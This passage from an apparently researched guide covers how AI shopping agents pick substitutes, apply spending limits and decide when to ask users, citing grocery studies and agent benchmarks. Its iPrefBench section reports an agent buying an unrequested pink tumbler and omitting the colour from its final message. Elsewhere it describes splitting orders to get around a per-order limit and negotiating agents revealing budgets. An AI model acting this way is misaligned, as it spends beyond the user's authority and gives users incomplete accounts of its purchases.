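Shoppers cared more about keeping the flavour when replacing cereal, crisps and pizza, but more about keeping the brand when replacing margarine and ketchup. Hoang and Breugelmans attribute this to how products differ within each category. Margarine brands range from basic to premium and each comes in only a few varieties, so the brand indicates quality. Cereal makers each sell many flavours, and whether chocolate is better than honey is a matter of taste.

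For products the researchers didn't test, an agent can count the brands and flavours to estimate which matters more. Their cereal range had 3 brands and 8 flavours, and their margarine range had 8 brands and 2 flavours. On this basis, they expect flavour to matter more for yoghurt, pasta and tuna, and brand to matter more for shampoo, laundry detergent and cooking oil.

The estimated size of the effect comes from a logit model, which converts a score U into a probability of acceptance, exp(U)/(1 + exp(U)). In the first wave of the experiment, a same-brand margarine that the shopper hadn't bought before had a score of 0.44, or a 61% chance of acceptance. Matching the flavour instead of the brand lowered the score by 0.73, which reduced the chance to 43%. For cereal, matching the flavour instead of the brand raised the chance from 15% to 41%.

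Familiar products did better in all five categories, often by 25 points or more. This comparison is less reliable than the one between flavour and brand, because the researchers didn't assign familiarity at random. They checked afterwards whether the substitute was on the participant's list, and people who buy many different cereals may be easier to please. The result still held when they controlled for the number of products each person bought.

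Hoang and Breugelmans combined these findings into a rule. For products like margarine, the grocer should offer a past purchase that shares either the brand or the flavour of the missing item. For products like cereal, it should generally offer a past purchase only if the flavour is the same. When no past purchase fits, the grocer should choose by the attribute that matters most in the category. Among shoppers who had a past purchase that the grocer could use, average acceptance rose from 66% with a randomly chosen past purchase to 75% with the rule. Offering a random past purchase is already a fairly good method, so the rule's gain over a random item from the shelf would be larger.

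No one in the experiment paid for anything or went without breakfast, which may be why price differences had no significant effect on acceptance. That result seems unlikely to hold for real shoppers. *Steering Consumers' Learning* (Zeyveld, 2024) used records of real decisions by a supermarket chain's customers, who ordered online and collected their groceries by car. Between February 2020 and March 2022, they accepted 85.0% of substitutes for granola bars, 88.0% for flavoured milk and 90.6% for frozen french fries.

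These rates are much higher than most of those in the simulation. The store's workers chose sensible substitutes rather than random ones, and a customer who refused usually went home without the item. Customers might accept a substitute they don't like under those conditions, so an agent shouldn't treat a 90% acceptance rate as evidence that nine in ten customers would have approved the choice in advance.

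Zeyveld's figures also show which differences put people off. Customers accepted 91% of substitute fries made from the same vegetable as the original, but only 69% of those made from a different one, such as sweet potato instead of potato. A change in size affected acceptance by only about one percentage point. For granola bars, changing between chewy and crunchy lowered acceptance from 86% to 75%, but changing the brand lowered it by only two points. Customers also accepted 89% of bars in a flavour they had bought before, compared with 82% of the others. Since workers chose the substitutes, these differences could partly reflect other things that varied at the same time, but they fit the simulation's finding that some attributes matter far more than others.

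The same paper gives a reason not to rely on the store's choice of best match. Customers who accept an unfamiliar brand sometimes buy it again. Zeyveld calculates that the store could raise its future profits from granola bars by offering mainstream brands, which earn it more, to customers who had only bought a budget brand. The chain wasn't doing this, but customers would find it hard to detect. A store can't steer customers this way if the agent chooses the replacement itself or names one in advance.

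Some products are poor candidates for substitution. Dora Bock and two colleagues ran five role-play experiments on orders that customers collect from a shop. In one, more than 250 people wrote reviews of the experience. Auburn University (2022), where Bock works, reports that people were easier to satisfy with substitutes for practical goods, such as paper towels, than for goods they buy for pleasure, such as coffee or perfume. Bock advises matching the specifications of practical goods, but not necessarily the brand. Matching either made little difference for goods bought for pleasure. RetailWire's *BOPIS substitution processes need work* (2022) quotes the researchers' paper, which concludes that highly pleasurable categories are "ill-suited for substitution offers altogether".

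The two sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results for ketchup. Auburn University's experiments use it as an example of a practical product, for which the brand should matter less, but Hoang and Breugelmans found that 71% accepted a substitute of the same brand and only 54.5% accepted one of the same flavour. One explanation is that people regard a brand's quality as part of the specification. Another is that some households treat ketchup as a staple, while others would notice a different one at once. An agent can use purchase histories to tell these households apart. If a user has bought three brands of ketchup in a year, the brand probably doesn't matter much to them.

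Sending a substitute can also be worse than sending nothing. *Navigating online order fulfillment failures* (Amorim, Eng-Larsson and Rooderkerk, 2025) found that customers of a large grocer took 7.22% longer on average to order again after an order arrived incomplete or altered, and that substitutions often made the delay longer. *Did you know that failures in online orders can represent revenue losses*, from INESC TEC, the Portuguese institute where Amorim works, puts the average delay at about 24 hours after a refund and almost double that after a substitution. The study covered 65,000 real orders, so it doesn't have the simulation's main weakness.

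The delay doesn't reflect annoyance alone, however, because a household that received the wrong rice still has rice, and so has less reason to shop again soon than one that received a refund. The finding undermines the assumption that sending a substitute is always better than sending nothing, but it doesn't show that shoppers would always rather go without.

### The order in which to decide

These findings suggest a procedure for an agent that discovers a missing item.

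1. Rule out every product that breaks a hard constraint, meaning a condition that the item must meet however good it is in other ways.
2. Identify what the item is for and when the user needs it.
3. Keep the products that match the attribute that matters most in that category.
4. Among those, prefer products that the user has bought before.
5. Compare unit prices.
6. Compare the best remaining candidate with leaving the item out.

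Hard constraints include allergies, medicines, religious rules and compatibility with something the user owns. They have to come first because an agent that only gives them a lot of weight can still break them. Suppose the user is allergic to nuts, and the agent gives a cereal bar 4 points for being free of nuts, 3 for the right flavour, 3 for being a past purchase and 2 for a good price. The agent would buy a bar with nuts that meets the other three criteria, which scores 8, over a nut-free bar that meets none of them, which scores 4.

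Human workers break hard constraints too. One shopper told Which? they had ordered lactose-free cheese and received ordinary cheese, and another said the shop had replaced a gluten-free item with one containing gluten. Both substitutes were probably close to the original in every respect the worker considered.

An agent should also treat missing information as a failure to meet the constraint. If a product page doesn't list a snack bar's ingredients, the agent shouldn't assume the bar is free of nuts. The same applies to a printer cartridge whose listing doesn't mention the user's printer. A substitute medicine must have the same active ingredient, strength and form, not just a similar name or purpose. Even then, it may be unsuitable because a doctor has told the user to take a particular product.

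Users don't always state their constraints. RetailWire's *How Can Substitutions Be Improved In Online Grocery?* (2025) describes a system that researchers led by Argentina's Universidad Torcuato Di Tella built with a European grocery platform. The system learned from past baskets that, for example, someone who often buys lactose-free milk is unlikely to accept ordinary dairy products. An agent can use purchase history to add a constraint like this, but it should be much more cautious about using it to remove one, because a carton of ordinary milk in last month's order might have been for a guest.

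The purpose comes second because it determines what counts as similar. The lemon toilet cleaner had the same scent as the juice and almost the same name, but it can't be used on pancakes. Knowing the purpose also lets the agent consider more substitutes. If the user wants buttermilk for scones, milk with a little lemon juice will do, though a search for products similar to buttermilk might not find it. If the agent doesn't know the purpose, it should stay close to the original item.

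Matching the main attribute takes priority over past purchases, although familiarity had a large effect in the simulation. Otherwise, an agent might replace salted crisps with prawn cocktail ones the user once bought for a party. The order matters less for products like margarine, where Hoang and Breugelmans would accept a past purchase that matches either the brand or the flavour.

The unit price, which is the price divided by the quantity, lets the agent compare packs of different sizes. The agent checks it late in the procedure because a lower price doesn't help if the product is wrong. However, a large price difference often means that the product is of a different kind. In the study that RetailWire describes, substitutes succeeded more often, by over 12 percentage points, once the system stopped suggesting products that cost over 50% more or less than the original. The complete system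 raised acceptance by 26% to 32% over the grocer's existing system.

The last step is to leave the item out, which doesn't mean the procedure has failed. The omission matters little if the household has some left or can buy more next week, but it matters more if other items in the basket depend on the missing one. If the agent leaves out burgers, for example, it should reconsider whether to buy the buns.

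### Tomatoes, cereal bars and a cake

The tomatoes are easy to replace. Plain tinned tomatoes pose no obvious problem for the nut allergy, but the agent should still check the label of anything with added sauce or pesto. The household wants the tomatoes for cooking, so the form matters more than the brand, and the first choice is another brand of chopped tomatoes. Whole plum tomatoes would also work if someone is willing to cut them up. Tomatoes with chilli would be a poor guess for a family with children unless the household has bought them before.

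Suppose the list asks for two 400-gram tins and the shop has two suitable products. A single tin of one brand costs $1.40, or 35 cents per 100 grams. A pack of four tins from another brand costs $4.40, or 27.5 cents per 100 grams. The pack is better value, but the household would spend $4.40 instead of $2.80 and get two tins it didn't request. With an $80 limit and a cake still to buy, the agent should choose the two single tins. If the household regularly buys the pack of four, the agent would have a reason to choose the pack instead.

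The hard constraint rules out most of the cereal bars. The agent should exclude any that contain nuts, carry a warning about possible traces, or have no ingredient list. Another flavour from the same brand may contain nuts even if the missing one does not. A different bar that the household has bought before is the best candidate, but the agent should still read its current label because manufacturers change recipes.

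Among the bars that pass, the agent can match the flavour first and then the texture, which mattered more than the brand to Zeyveld's granola bar buyers. If none pass, it should leave the bars out of the order. The children may complain about their lunchboxes, but the household can try another shop next week.

The safe bar could also sell out after checkout, before a worker reaches the shelf. Naming a second bar is not enough if the service falls back on the best match when that one is out too. For an item with an allergy constraint, the agent should therefore choose "refund" or "don't replace" where the shop offers it. Some shops, such as Ocado, don't let customers refuse substitutes in advance. In that case, the agent should either make sure the user knows that someone has to check the bars at the door or buy them elsewhere.

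The cake has to meet the same allergy constraint, and many cakes contain almonds or come from bakeries that use nuts. It also has to arrive by Saturday. If several cakes pass both tests, the procedure is much less helpful for choosing among them, because the attribute that matters might be the flavour, the size, or the dinosaur on top. Last year's cake may be a poor guide, since it may have been for a different child. Birthday cake is also one of the most pleasurable groceries, so Bock's results suggest that a substitute will probably disappoint even if it shares an attribute with the original.

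The agent shouldn't just leave the cake out, since a birthday with the second-best cake is better than one with no cake. It can find the two or three cakes that are safe and available in time, check whether another shop has the original, and note the price of each. It should probably then ask the user to choose.

### How AI agents handle missing items

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents make choices like these the way a particular user would want. Researchers from Ohio State University and Apple published the benchmark on 27 October 2026. It runs on a simulated iPhone with 26 made-up apps, including a grocery service and an online shop, all filled with one fictional person's data. The agent receives a log of 3,051 of this person's actions, such as orders, payments and messages, and then has to carry out 130 tasks whose instructions leave something out.

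The researchers designed each gap so that the agent could fill it in only one way. Some missing details, such as the user's usual restaurant, are in the log. Only the user knows others, such as how many people are coming to dinner. The agent can ask a language model playing the user, which answers only what it is asked. In 13 of the tasks, the user's usual choice is unavailable. The agent should notice this, tell the user, and either get an acceptable alternative or stop.

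The benchmark gives separate scores for action completion, which is whether the agent did what the instruction required, such as placing an order, and personalisation, which is whether it made the choices this user wanted. A task counts as a full success only if the agent gets everything right. Another language model does the scoring, and it agreed with human judges on 97% of the full-success decisions the researchers checked.

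| Agent | Action completion | Personalisation | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 64.8% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 63.9% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 60.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 58.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 55.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 54.4% | 26.2% |

The agents could generally operate the apps but were worse at working out what the user wanted, especially when the log didn't contain the answer. Claude Opus 5 got 76.3% of the choices right when the log contained the answer and 51.3% when only the user knew it. It asked for 44% of the information that only the user could provide, and the other agents asked for less.

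A purchase history does help. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B no log, it correctly made 35% of the choices that depended on the log. This rose to 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and adding the rest of the log didn't improve it. An agent looking for a substitute may need only a short list of related purchases. More history didn't help the model recognise which choices the log left open.

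The agents behaved somewhat better when something was visibly unavailable. They asked 2.3 times as many questions in those 13 tasks as they did overall, and all seven were correct on more of the choices that depended on the user. An empty search result seems to be a clearer signal to pause than a detail missing from the instruction. Ning and colleagues still describe three ways in which agents went wrong, but they present them as individual cases, so it isn't clear how common each one is.

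In the first case, the user wanted the ribeye steak from an earlier Costco order. The agent couldn't find any, so it tried ten different queries and browsed the meat section twice until it reached the 50-step limit with an empty cart. The user would have accepted a New York strip steak, from another familiar shop if necessary. The agent never considered a substitute because it treated the missing product as a failed search.

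In the second, the user asked the agent to reorder an insulated tumbler. The agent correctly identified the model and the colour, cream, from the log. It then noticed that cream might be out of stock and that the page had selected a pink called Rose Quartz. It pressed "Buy Now" to see what would happen, and bought the pink tumbler. Its final message mentioned the model and size but not the colour.

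The user would have accepted black. The original order in the log hinted at this because it also included a black water bottle, though one bottle is weak evidence. The agent had just looked up the tumbler's color, but it mistakenly accepted the shop's preselected option. Two tumblers of the same model keep coffee equally hot, but people who carry one every day usually care what it looks like.

The third case was a weekly order from the grocer Trader Joe's. The user had bought Mandarin Orange Chicken in every previous order from the shop, but this time it was missing. The agent considered searching for other chicken, then moved on to the gnocchi and placed the order without any chicken. The simulated user would have accepted grilled chicken breast strips, and would have named them if the agent had asked.

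Leaving the chicken out could have been reasonable if the agent had looked at the alternatives and found none suitable. But it didn't look at them, even though chicken seemed, judging by the log, to be the most regular item in the user's weekly shop. In an earlier order, the user had asked for no replacement for the ice cream cones and only a refund for the eggs, but had left no such note for the chicken.

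## Setting and applying a price limit

The replacement cake costs more than the one that sold out, so the agent has to work out whether it is still within the household's "$80 limit". That depends on what the limit covers, which the household didn't specify.

### What a limit can apply to

A user can limit what the agent spends on an item, on an order, over a period or with a particular merchant, and each kind of limit catches different mistakes.

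| Limit | Example | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per item | $25 for a cake | One absurdly expensive item | Ten cakes at $20 each |
| Per order | $80 for this shop | A basket that adds up to too much | A second order the next day |
| Per period | $350 a month on groceries | Small purchases that add up | The whole month's money in one order |
| Per merchant | $50 a month at an unfamiliar shop | Heavy spending at that shop | The same spending elsewhere |

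An agent can get around a limit per order by splitting the order. If the limit is $80 and the basket costs $95, it could place one order for $50 and another for $45. The household would still pay $95, probably plus a second delivery fee, even though it set the limit to control what the week's groceries cost. The agent should therefore add together all the orders that serve the same instruction. A second order can be sensible, for instance if only another shop has safe cereal bars, but its cost counts towards the same $80. A monthly limit makes splitting pointless because it covers both orders.

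### Listed price and full cost

Added charges can exceed the listed price. The eggs that Operator bought were listed at $13.19, but the bill was $31.43. A $15 limit on the listed price would have allowed that purchase.

Most people who set a price limit probably mean the total they will pay, which for groceries includes delivery, service fees, any tip and any tax. Refundable deposits are less clear, because the user gets the money back but can't spend it in the meantime. An agent could leave deposits out of an item's limit but still count them against what the user can afford this month.

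Renewals cause the opposite problem, because most of the cost comes later. A delivery membership priced at $1 for the first month and $15 a month after that adds $1 to today's order but costs $166 over the first year if nobody cancels it. An agent that counted only the first payment would underestimate the cost of almost any subscription.

Merchants often don't publish enough for an agent to work out the full cost. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, assessed 330 merchants with online stores and could determine the total from published information for only 18. The number is low partly because some sites blocked the researchers' programs, which identified themselves as automated. An agent may also learn more by filling a cart and going as far as the payment page.

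In one case, an agent has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page gives a nightly rate and states that it includes a mandatory charge, but doesn't mention tax. Since May 2025, a US rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to show the total price, but they may leave out government charges and shipping if they disclose them before the customer agrees to pay. A page can therefore comply with the rule without showing the full price, which the agent needs to check against its budget.

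An upper bound on the total may be enough for the agent to apply a price limit. Suppose a hotel room costs $540 before tax and the agent knows that local taxes can't exceed 20%. The stay then costs at most $648, which is within a $700 limit. If the limit is $600, the agent needs the exact total before it pays.

Fees shown late in a purchase also affect what people buy. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite field experiments in which people bought more goods, and better ones, when fees appeared late, and tended to keep a choice they had made because of a low base price. An agent can avoid this by comparing the shops again once it knows each shop's total price.

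The total can rise after payment because some grocers charge the higher price when a worker picks a more expensive substitute. A $79.50 order may then exceed an $80 limit. If the limit is strict, the agent should leave a small margin or refuse substitutes for the expensive items.

### Reading "$80 limit"

Suppose the household's goods come to $74 with the original cake, the replacement costs $4 more, and delivery is $5. The total is then 74 + 4 + 5 = $83. With the original cake, the total would have been $79 including delivery, which is under the limit, so whether the limit covered delivery only mattered once the cake ran out.

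| What "$80 limit" might mean | Amount that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The goods alone | $78 | $2 to spare |
| Everything the household pays for the order | $83 | $3 over |
| Roughly $80 | $83 | Close enough |
| All of this week's groceries, with $12 already spent | $95 | $15 over |

The third reading is hard to defend. "Limit" means a maximum, and $83 is above it, much as 26 shillings and sixpence was below 27 for the South African meal brokers. The fourth needs some support, such as a standing instruction about the weekly budget. Past orders might decide between the first two. If the household has set the same limit before and approved totals of $84, it probably doesn't count delivery toward the limit. Without such evidence, the agent should assume the limit covers everything, because this is the more natural meaning and commits the household to spending less.

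On that reading, the agent has to save $3. It should first check whether a cheaper delivery slot would still get the cake there by Saturday, since a $2 slot would bring the total to exactly $80 without changing the basket. It could also drop something the household can easily do without for a week, such as a $3.50 pack of kitchen roll, which would bring the total to $79.50. It could choose a cheaper cake, but the family may care far more about the cake than about $3.

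The agent probably has to ask about the cake anyway, so it can mention the total cost in the same message. It could explain that the closest match takes the order to $83, and that dropping the kitchen roll or choosing a plainer cake would bring it back under $80. If the extra $3 had come from the tomatoes instead, it would hardly be worth interrupting the shopper to ask, and the agent could just choose a cheaper brand.

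### A limit is not a target

If the limit is $80 and the list comes to $62, the household should pay $62. An agent that treats the other $18 as available might upgrade the coffee or stop looking for lower prices.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models negotiate with each other over electronics, vehicles and property. They told the buyers to get the lowest price they could, and gave them budgets ranging from 80% of the wholesale price to 120% of the retail price. Buyers with larger budgets tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as it was within budget. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels, probably in part because buyers with tight budgets needed a large discount to stay within them.

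The overpayments are more convincing evidence. Some buyers with a budget above the retail price paid more than retail, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it. The researchers had instructed them not to reveal it unless necessary. The stronger models tested, including GPT-4.1 and o3, did not overpay. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but a shopping agent still has no good reason to tell a seller its limit.

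### Why a ceiling can be the right form of delegation

Economists have a theory of when a ceiling is the best rule. In this theory, a principal lets a better-informed agent make a decision, although their preferences differ somewhat. The principal can't check what the agent knows and can only restrict its choices. Bengt Holmström introduced this problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. Ball and Gao recount in *Benefiting from Bias* (2023) that Holmström proved that, under simple assumptions, the best rule is an interval, which lets the agent choose anything between two bounds.

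*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) derives the best rule for a much wider range of cases and finds that an interval is still optimal when the two parties' preferences are close enough. In its model, the principal can't promise payments that depend on the agent's decision. This assumption suits shopping agents well, because a bonus wouldn't motivate software.

A shopping agent might tend to overspend because its provider earns a commission, or because sellers have learned to influence it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) treats a seller's marketing cue as a hidden discount because the cue, like a lower price, makes an agent more likely to choose the product.

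Suppose the right amount to spend in a given week is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The right amount is what the user would choose if they knew everything the agent has found out. The agent knows this amount but prefers to spend $10 more. The user's loss is the square of the error, so overspending by $10 produces a loss of 100 points and overspending by $20 produces a loss of 400.

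A cap makes a difference only in weeks when the agent would otherwise exceed it, which are the weeks when the right amount is more than the cap minus $10. In all of those weeks, the agent spends exactly the cap. With squared losses, the best single amount for a group of weeks is the average of the right amounts. These are spread evenly between the cap minus 10 and 100, so their average is the midpoint:

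cap = (cap − 10 + 100) / 2

Doubling both sides gives 2 × cap = cap + 90, so the best cap is $90. If the agent prefers to overspend by b dollars, for any b below 50, the same steps give a best cap of 100 − b dollars, so a more biased agent should have less discretion.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The user always spends $50 | 833 |
| $70 cap | 153 |
| $80 cap | 100 |
| $90 cap | 87 |
| $100 cap | 93 |
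| No cap | 100 |

Most of the benefit comes from delegating at all, because the agent's knowledge of the week is worth far more than its bias costs. The cap helps only modestly, since the agent still overspends by the full $10 whenever the right amount is below $80. Setting the cap too low does more harm than setting it too high. In this example, an $80 cap is no better than no cap, and a $70 cap is clearly worse.

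In the model, the agent always knows the right amount, so it never makes an honest error. If the agent had no bias, the formula would put the cap at $100, where it would never restrict spending. A real user would still want a cap in case the agent misreads a quantity and orders ten cakes, because a total far above anything plausible is almost certainly a mistake, whatever caused it.

This analysis also leaves out price shocks. If food prices rise and the right amount to spend can be as much as $110, the best cap becomes $100, and a household that keeps its old cap will start losing items it wanted.

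To calculate the cap, the user also has to know the range of reasonable totals and the size of the agent's bias. Someone who types "$80 limit" has not done this calculation, and may reconsider the limit once they see which cake it rules out. Squared losses count $10 too much and $10 too little as equally bad, which is wrong for someone with only $80 in the bank.

Ball and Gao extend the analysis to an agent that must work to find out the right amount to spend. If the agent's bias is small, the best rule sets a cap and also bans a range of amounts below it. The banned range includes the amount the agent would choose without looking, which gives it a reason to look. Few users would ban totals between $40 and $60, but requiring the agent to compare three shops before it buys would serve the same purpose.

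In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2025) study an organisation whose purchasing division spends too freely. Under certain assumptions about suppliers' costs, the organisation can set a maximum price for each quantity and let the division agree to any deal within that limit. A household could similarly allow $1.60 for one tin of tomatoes and $5 for four, which would be more useful than a single limit on tomatoes.

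### Hard, soft and relative limits

Under a hard limit, the agent can't spend more until the user changes the limit. This makes sense when overspending would do real harm, such as overdrawing the user's account. A hard limit needs no judgement from the agent, and the payment system can enforce it even if the agent malfunctions. Its weakness is that it blocks a small overrun with a good reason, such as $83 for a birthday week, just as it blocks $830.

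With a soft limit, the agent must ask before exceeding it, but the user only has to approve that particular purchase. The user can see the actual cake and its price before deciding, which resolves much of the uncertainty that the economic model ignores. But the question interrupts the user, who may not answer in time. If there is no answer in time, the agent should treat the limit as hard. If a user says yes every week, the limit is probably too low.

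A relative limit compares the price with what the user usually pays. For example, the user could tell the agent to ask about anything that costs 25% more than usual. If a household usually pays $5 for a dozen eggs, the agent would have asked about the $13.19 eggs, which an $80 order limit would have allowed. The user also doesn't have to set 30 separate item limits. An unusually low price can be a warning too. One of Shimizu and colleagues' test cases is an unexplained deep discount from a new, unrated seller.

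Relative limits need a purchase history, so they don't work for a new user. They can also drift upward: if the agent accepts increases of up to 20% and each purchase becomes the new normal price, the user could be paying more than double after four purchases (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Comparing prices with the median of the past year would slow this. When most prices rise at once, a relative limit could lead the agent to ask about every item in the basket, so it should combine these questions into one.

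The three kinds work well together. The household could have the agent ask about any item that costs 25% more than usual and any order above $80, and set a hard limit of $90. The agent would then ask one question about the $83 order and would be unable to place a $95 order.

### How well agents keep to a budget

*ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in a simulated shop with more than 2.5 million products from the retailer Lazada. In 250 of the 900 test tasks, the agent had to apply a voucher's rules and find a set of products within a budget. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded in 31.6% of these tasks and GPT-4.1 in 30.4%, though GPT-4.1 succeeded in 59.6% of tasks where it only had to find one product. A small model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 8.4% to 33.2% on the budget tasks after the researchers trained it for the benchmark.

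An agent succeeded only if the total was within the budget and every product matched the one the researchers had in mind, so these low scores don't mean that the agents usually overspent. When the researchers examined 60 of GPT-4.1's failures across all types of task, the most common cause was a missing or mismatched product attribute. *Shopping Companion* (2026) also found that tasks combining a budget with compatible products and personal preferences were difficult for every model it tested.

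*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures compliance with a budget more directly. The researchers, from the Chinese retailer JD.com, wrote 291 tasks that require several products, such as accessories for a new phone or a meal for a group. For each task, they first had an AI agent assemble a basket that a customer could buy, then calculated its cost and wrote a request and budget to fit it. Every task therefore has at least one solution, but the agent being tested can propose any other basket that meets the request.

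A program then recalculates the final payment, including discounts and delivery fees. Each task comes with five or six coupons, some of which can't be used together, and the agent has to find the cheapest combination for its basket. Even with two coupons, the total can depend on the order in which they are applied. For example, a basket might cost 150 yuan plus 5 yuan for delivery, with one coupon for 20 yuan off and another for 10% off. The benchmark subtracts the 20 yuan first, leaving 130, then takes off 10% to get 117, and adds delivery for a total of 122. Applying the percentage first would give a total of 120.

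The table shows the percentage of tasks in which selected models met each requirement, with thinking mode on and off. The last column also requires suitable products, a clear explanation and accurate figures in the agent's reply.

| Model | Met the budget (on / off) | Best coupons (on / off) | Everything right (on / off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.3 / 61.9 | 94.2 / 39.2 | 61.2 / 14.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.5 / 78.4 | 91.8 / 68.4 | 52.9 / 30.2 |
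| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.3 / 82.8 | 93.8 / 79.4 | 50.2 / 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.1 / 73.5 | 91.1 / 76.6 | 49.5 / 21.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8 / 65.6 | 77.0 / 43.6 | 44.0 / 14.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.2 / 74.6 | 27.1 / 64.3 | 5.2 / 12.4 |

Thinking helped most models, especially GPT-5.5. Qwen3.6-27B did worse with it, apparently because it relied on its own arithmetic. Its calculator calls fell from 4.21 to 1.19 per task, and it made more calculation errors. Shopping agents should use a calculator for totals.

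When the request gave a maximum, the agents met it 85% of the time, averaged over all 11 models and both modes. The maximum was at least 15% above the cost of the basket the researchers already knew about, so roughly one answer in seven failed a limit that wasn't especially tight. That failure rate is too high to rely on the model alone to enforce a strict limit. Real shops could be harder, because the benchmark shows the agent every fee and doesn't charge for shipping ordinary products. But the agents only proposed baskets, and a real checkout page would have shown them the total before they paid.

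Agents met 87% of budgets stated as a range, such as 250 to 350 yuan, but only 49% of those stated as an approximate figure, such as "around 300 yuan". They spent too little in 36% of the approximate cases, which suggests that they often read "around" as a maximum.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the purchase. Li and colleagues accepted totals within about 15% of the stated figure, based on a questionnaire in which 35 people gave the lowest and highest payments they would still call "about" that amount. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above. But the questionnaire required everyone to give a lowest amount. Few households would complain if "around $80" of groceries cost $60 and nothing was missing. Someone who asks for a wedding present at around $80 usually does have a minimum in mind, and would do better to give the agent a range.

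## Deciding when to interrupt the user

The agent could send one message to find out what the household means by "$80 limit" and whether the second-best cake is acceptable. But every question takes some of the time the user hoped to save, and an order of thirty items could raise dozens of questions, so the agent needs a way to decide which ones are worth asking.

### The choice as a calculation

The calculation below adapts one from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which is about software that shares control of a task with its user. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected value for the user. Doing nothing was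 best at low probabilities, acting at high ones, and asking in between.

Suppose a shopping agent has picked the best substitute it can find for a missing item. It can buy the substitute, ask the user first, or leave the item out. An acceptable substitute counts as a loss of 0. Let p be the chance that the substitute is acceptable, L the loss from buying an unacceptable one, S the loss from going without, and c the loss from interrupting the user with a question. L is greater than S because a user who receives an unacceptable substitute still lacks the right item and has also paid for something they don't want.

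If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it leaves the item out, the loss is S. If it asks, the user always loses c, and also loses S if they say no and go without, which happens with probability 1 − p. The expected loss from asking is therefore c + (1 − p)S.

Asking is therefore better than buying when c + (1 − p)S < (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

(1 − p)(L − S) > c

It is better than leaving the item out when c + (1 − p)S < S, which simplifies to

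pS > c

The agent should ask only if both conditions hold. The table applies them to the household's three missing items, assuming each question takes 50 cents' worth of the user's attention.

| Item | p | L | S | Loss if it buys | Loss if it leaves it out | Loss if it asks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopped tomatoes | 0.9 | $3 | $2 | $0.30 | $2.00 | $0.70 | Buy |
| Birthday cake | 0.6 | $25 | $15 | $10.00 | $15.00 | $6.50 | Ask |
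| Cereal bars, unclear allergen label | 0.95 | $500 | $3 | $25.00 | $3.00 | $0.65 | Ask |

When deciding whether to ask the user, the agent should consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how confident it is. Asking about the tomatoes would cost 50 cents and prevent an average loss of 10 cents, so the agent shouldn't ask. It is more confident about the cereal bars, but it should ask about them because a mistake would be much worse.

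The two conditions mean that asking is best when p is between c/S and 1 − c/(L − S). For the cake, this range is about 3% to 95%, so the agent can be badly wrong about p and still make the right choice. For the tomatoes, the range is only 25% to 50%.

### What to do if nobody answers

If the user doesn't answer, the agent should buy the item when (1 − p)L is less than S and otherwise leave it out. On the figures above, it should buy the cake, since the expected loss is $10 if it buys and $15 if it doesn't, but skip the cereal bars, where buying has an expected loss of $25 and skipping a loss of $3. The agent should decide item by item, because using the same fallback for the whole order would get one of these wrong.

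LookOut's fallback was always to do nothing. It waited for a reply, and waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help. If no reply came, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This was harmless because the user could open the calendar later, but a cake bought on Sunday would be too late for the household's birthday celebration.

The agent can also account for the chance that the user won't reply in time. An answer about the cake lowers the expected loss from $10 to $6, not counting the cost of the question, so it is worth $4. The question costs 50 cents, so it is worth asking when the chance of a timely answer is above one in eight. A user in a meeting is probably likely enough to answer, but one on a long flight may not be.

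The user must agree beforehand to any fallback that spends money, and the fallback must respect the other limits. The replacement cake brings the household's order to $83, so if the user doesn't answer, the agent should buy the cake and drop the $3.50 kitchen roll.

### Why the probability is the weak point

Users have some idea how much they would mind the wrong cake, but the agent has to estimate p itself. It can start with the rate at which shoppers accept similar substitutes, then adjust that rate as this user accepts or refuses them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, suggest this kind of updating for the chance that an agent performs a step correctly. For substitutes, an agent could start as if it had seen eight acceptances and two refusals, which puts p at 0.8. If the user then refused two substitutes, p would fall to 8/12, or about 0.67.

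An agent can also estimate p badly because it fails to use something it has already read. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screens, stopped agents on the final review page and asked them whether to go ahead with a harmful action. The agents chose to stop in 29–45% of tasks when the fact that made the action harmful was on that page, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email several steps earlier. A shopping agent that learned about a nut allergy at the start could therefore estimate p at checkout as if there were no allergy. Repeating the user's constraints to the model just before it commits to a purchase should help.

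Agents may not respond properly to c either. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions, a budget and a price for each kind of search. When the budget was raised enough to afford the more expensive research, GPT-5.4's use of it rose from 0% to only 3%. Research differs from grocery shopping, and GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, but the result is a reason to do the calculation in ordinary code and use the model only for the estimates.

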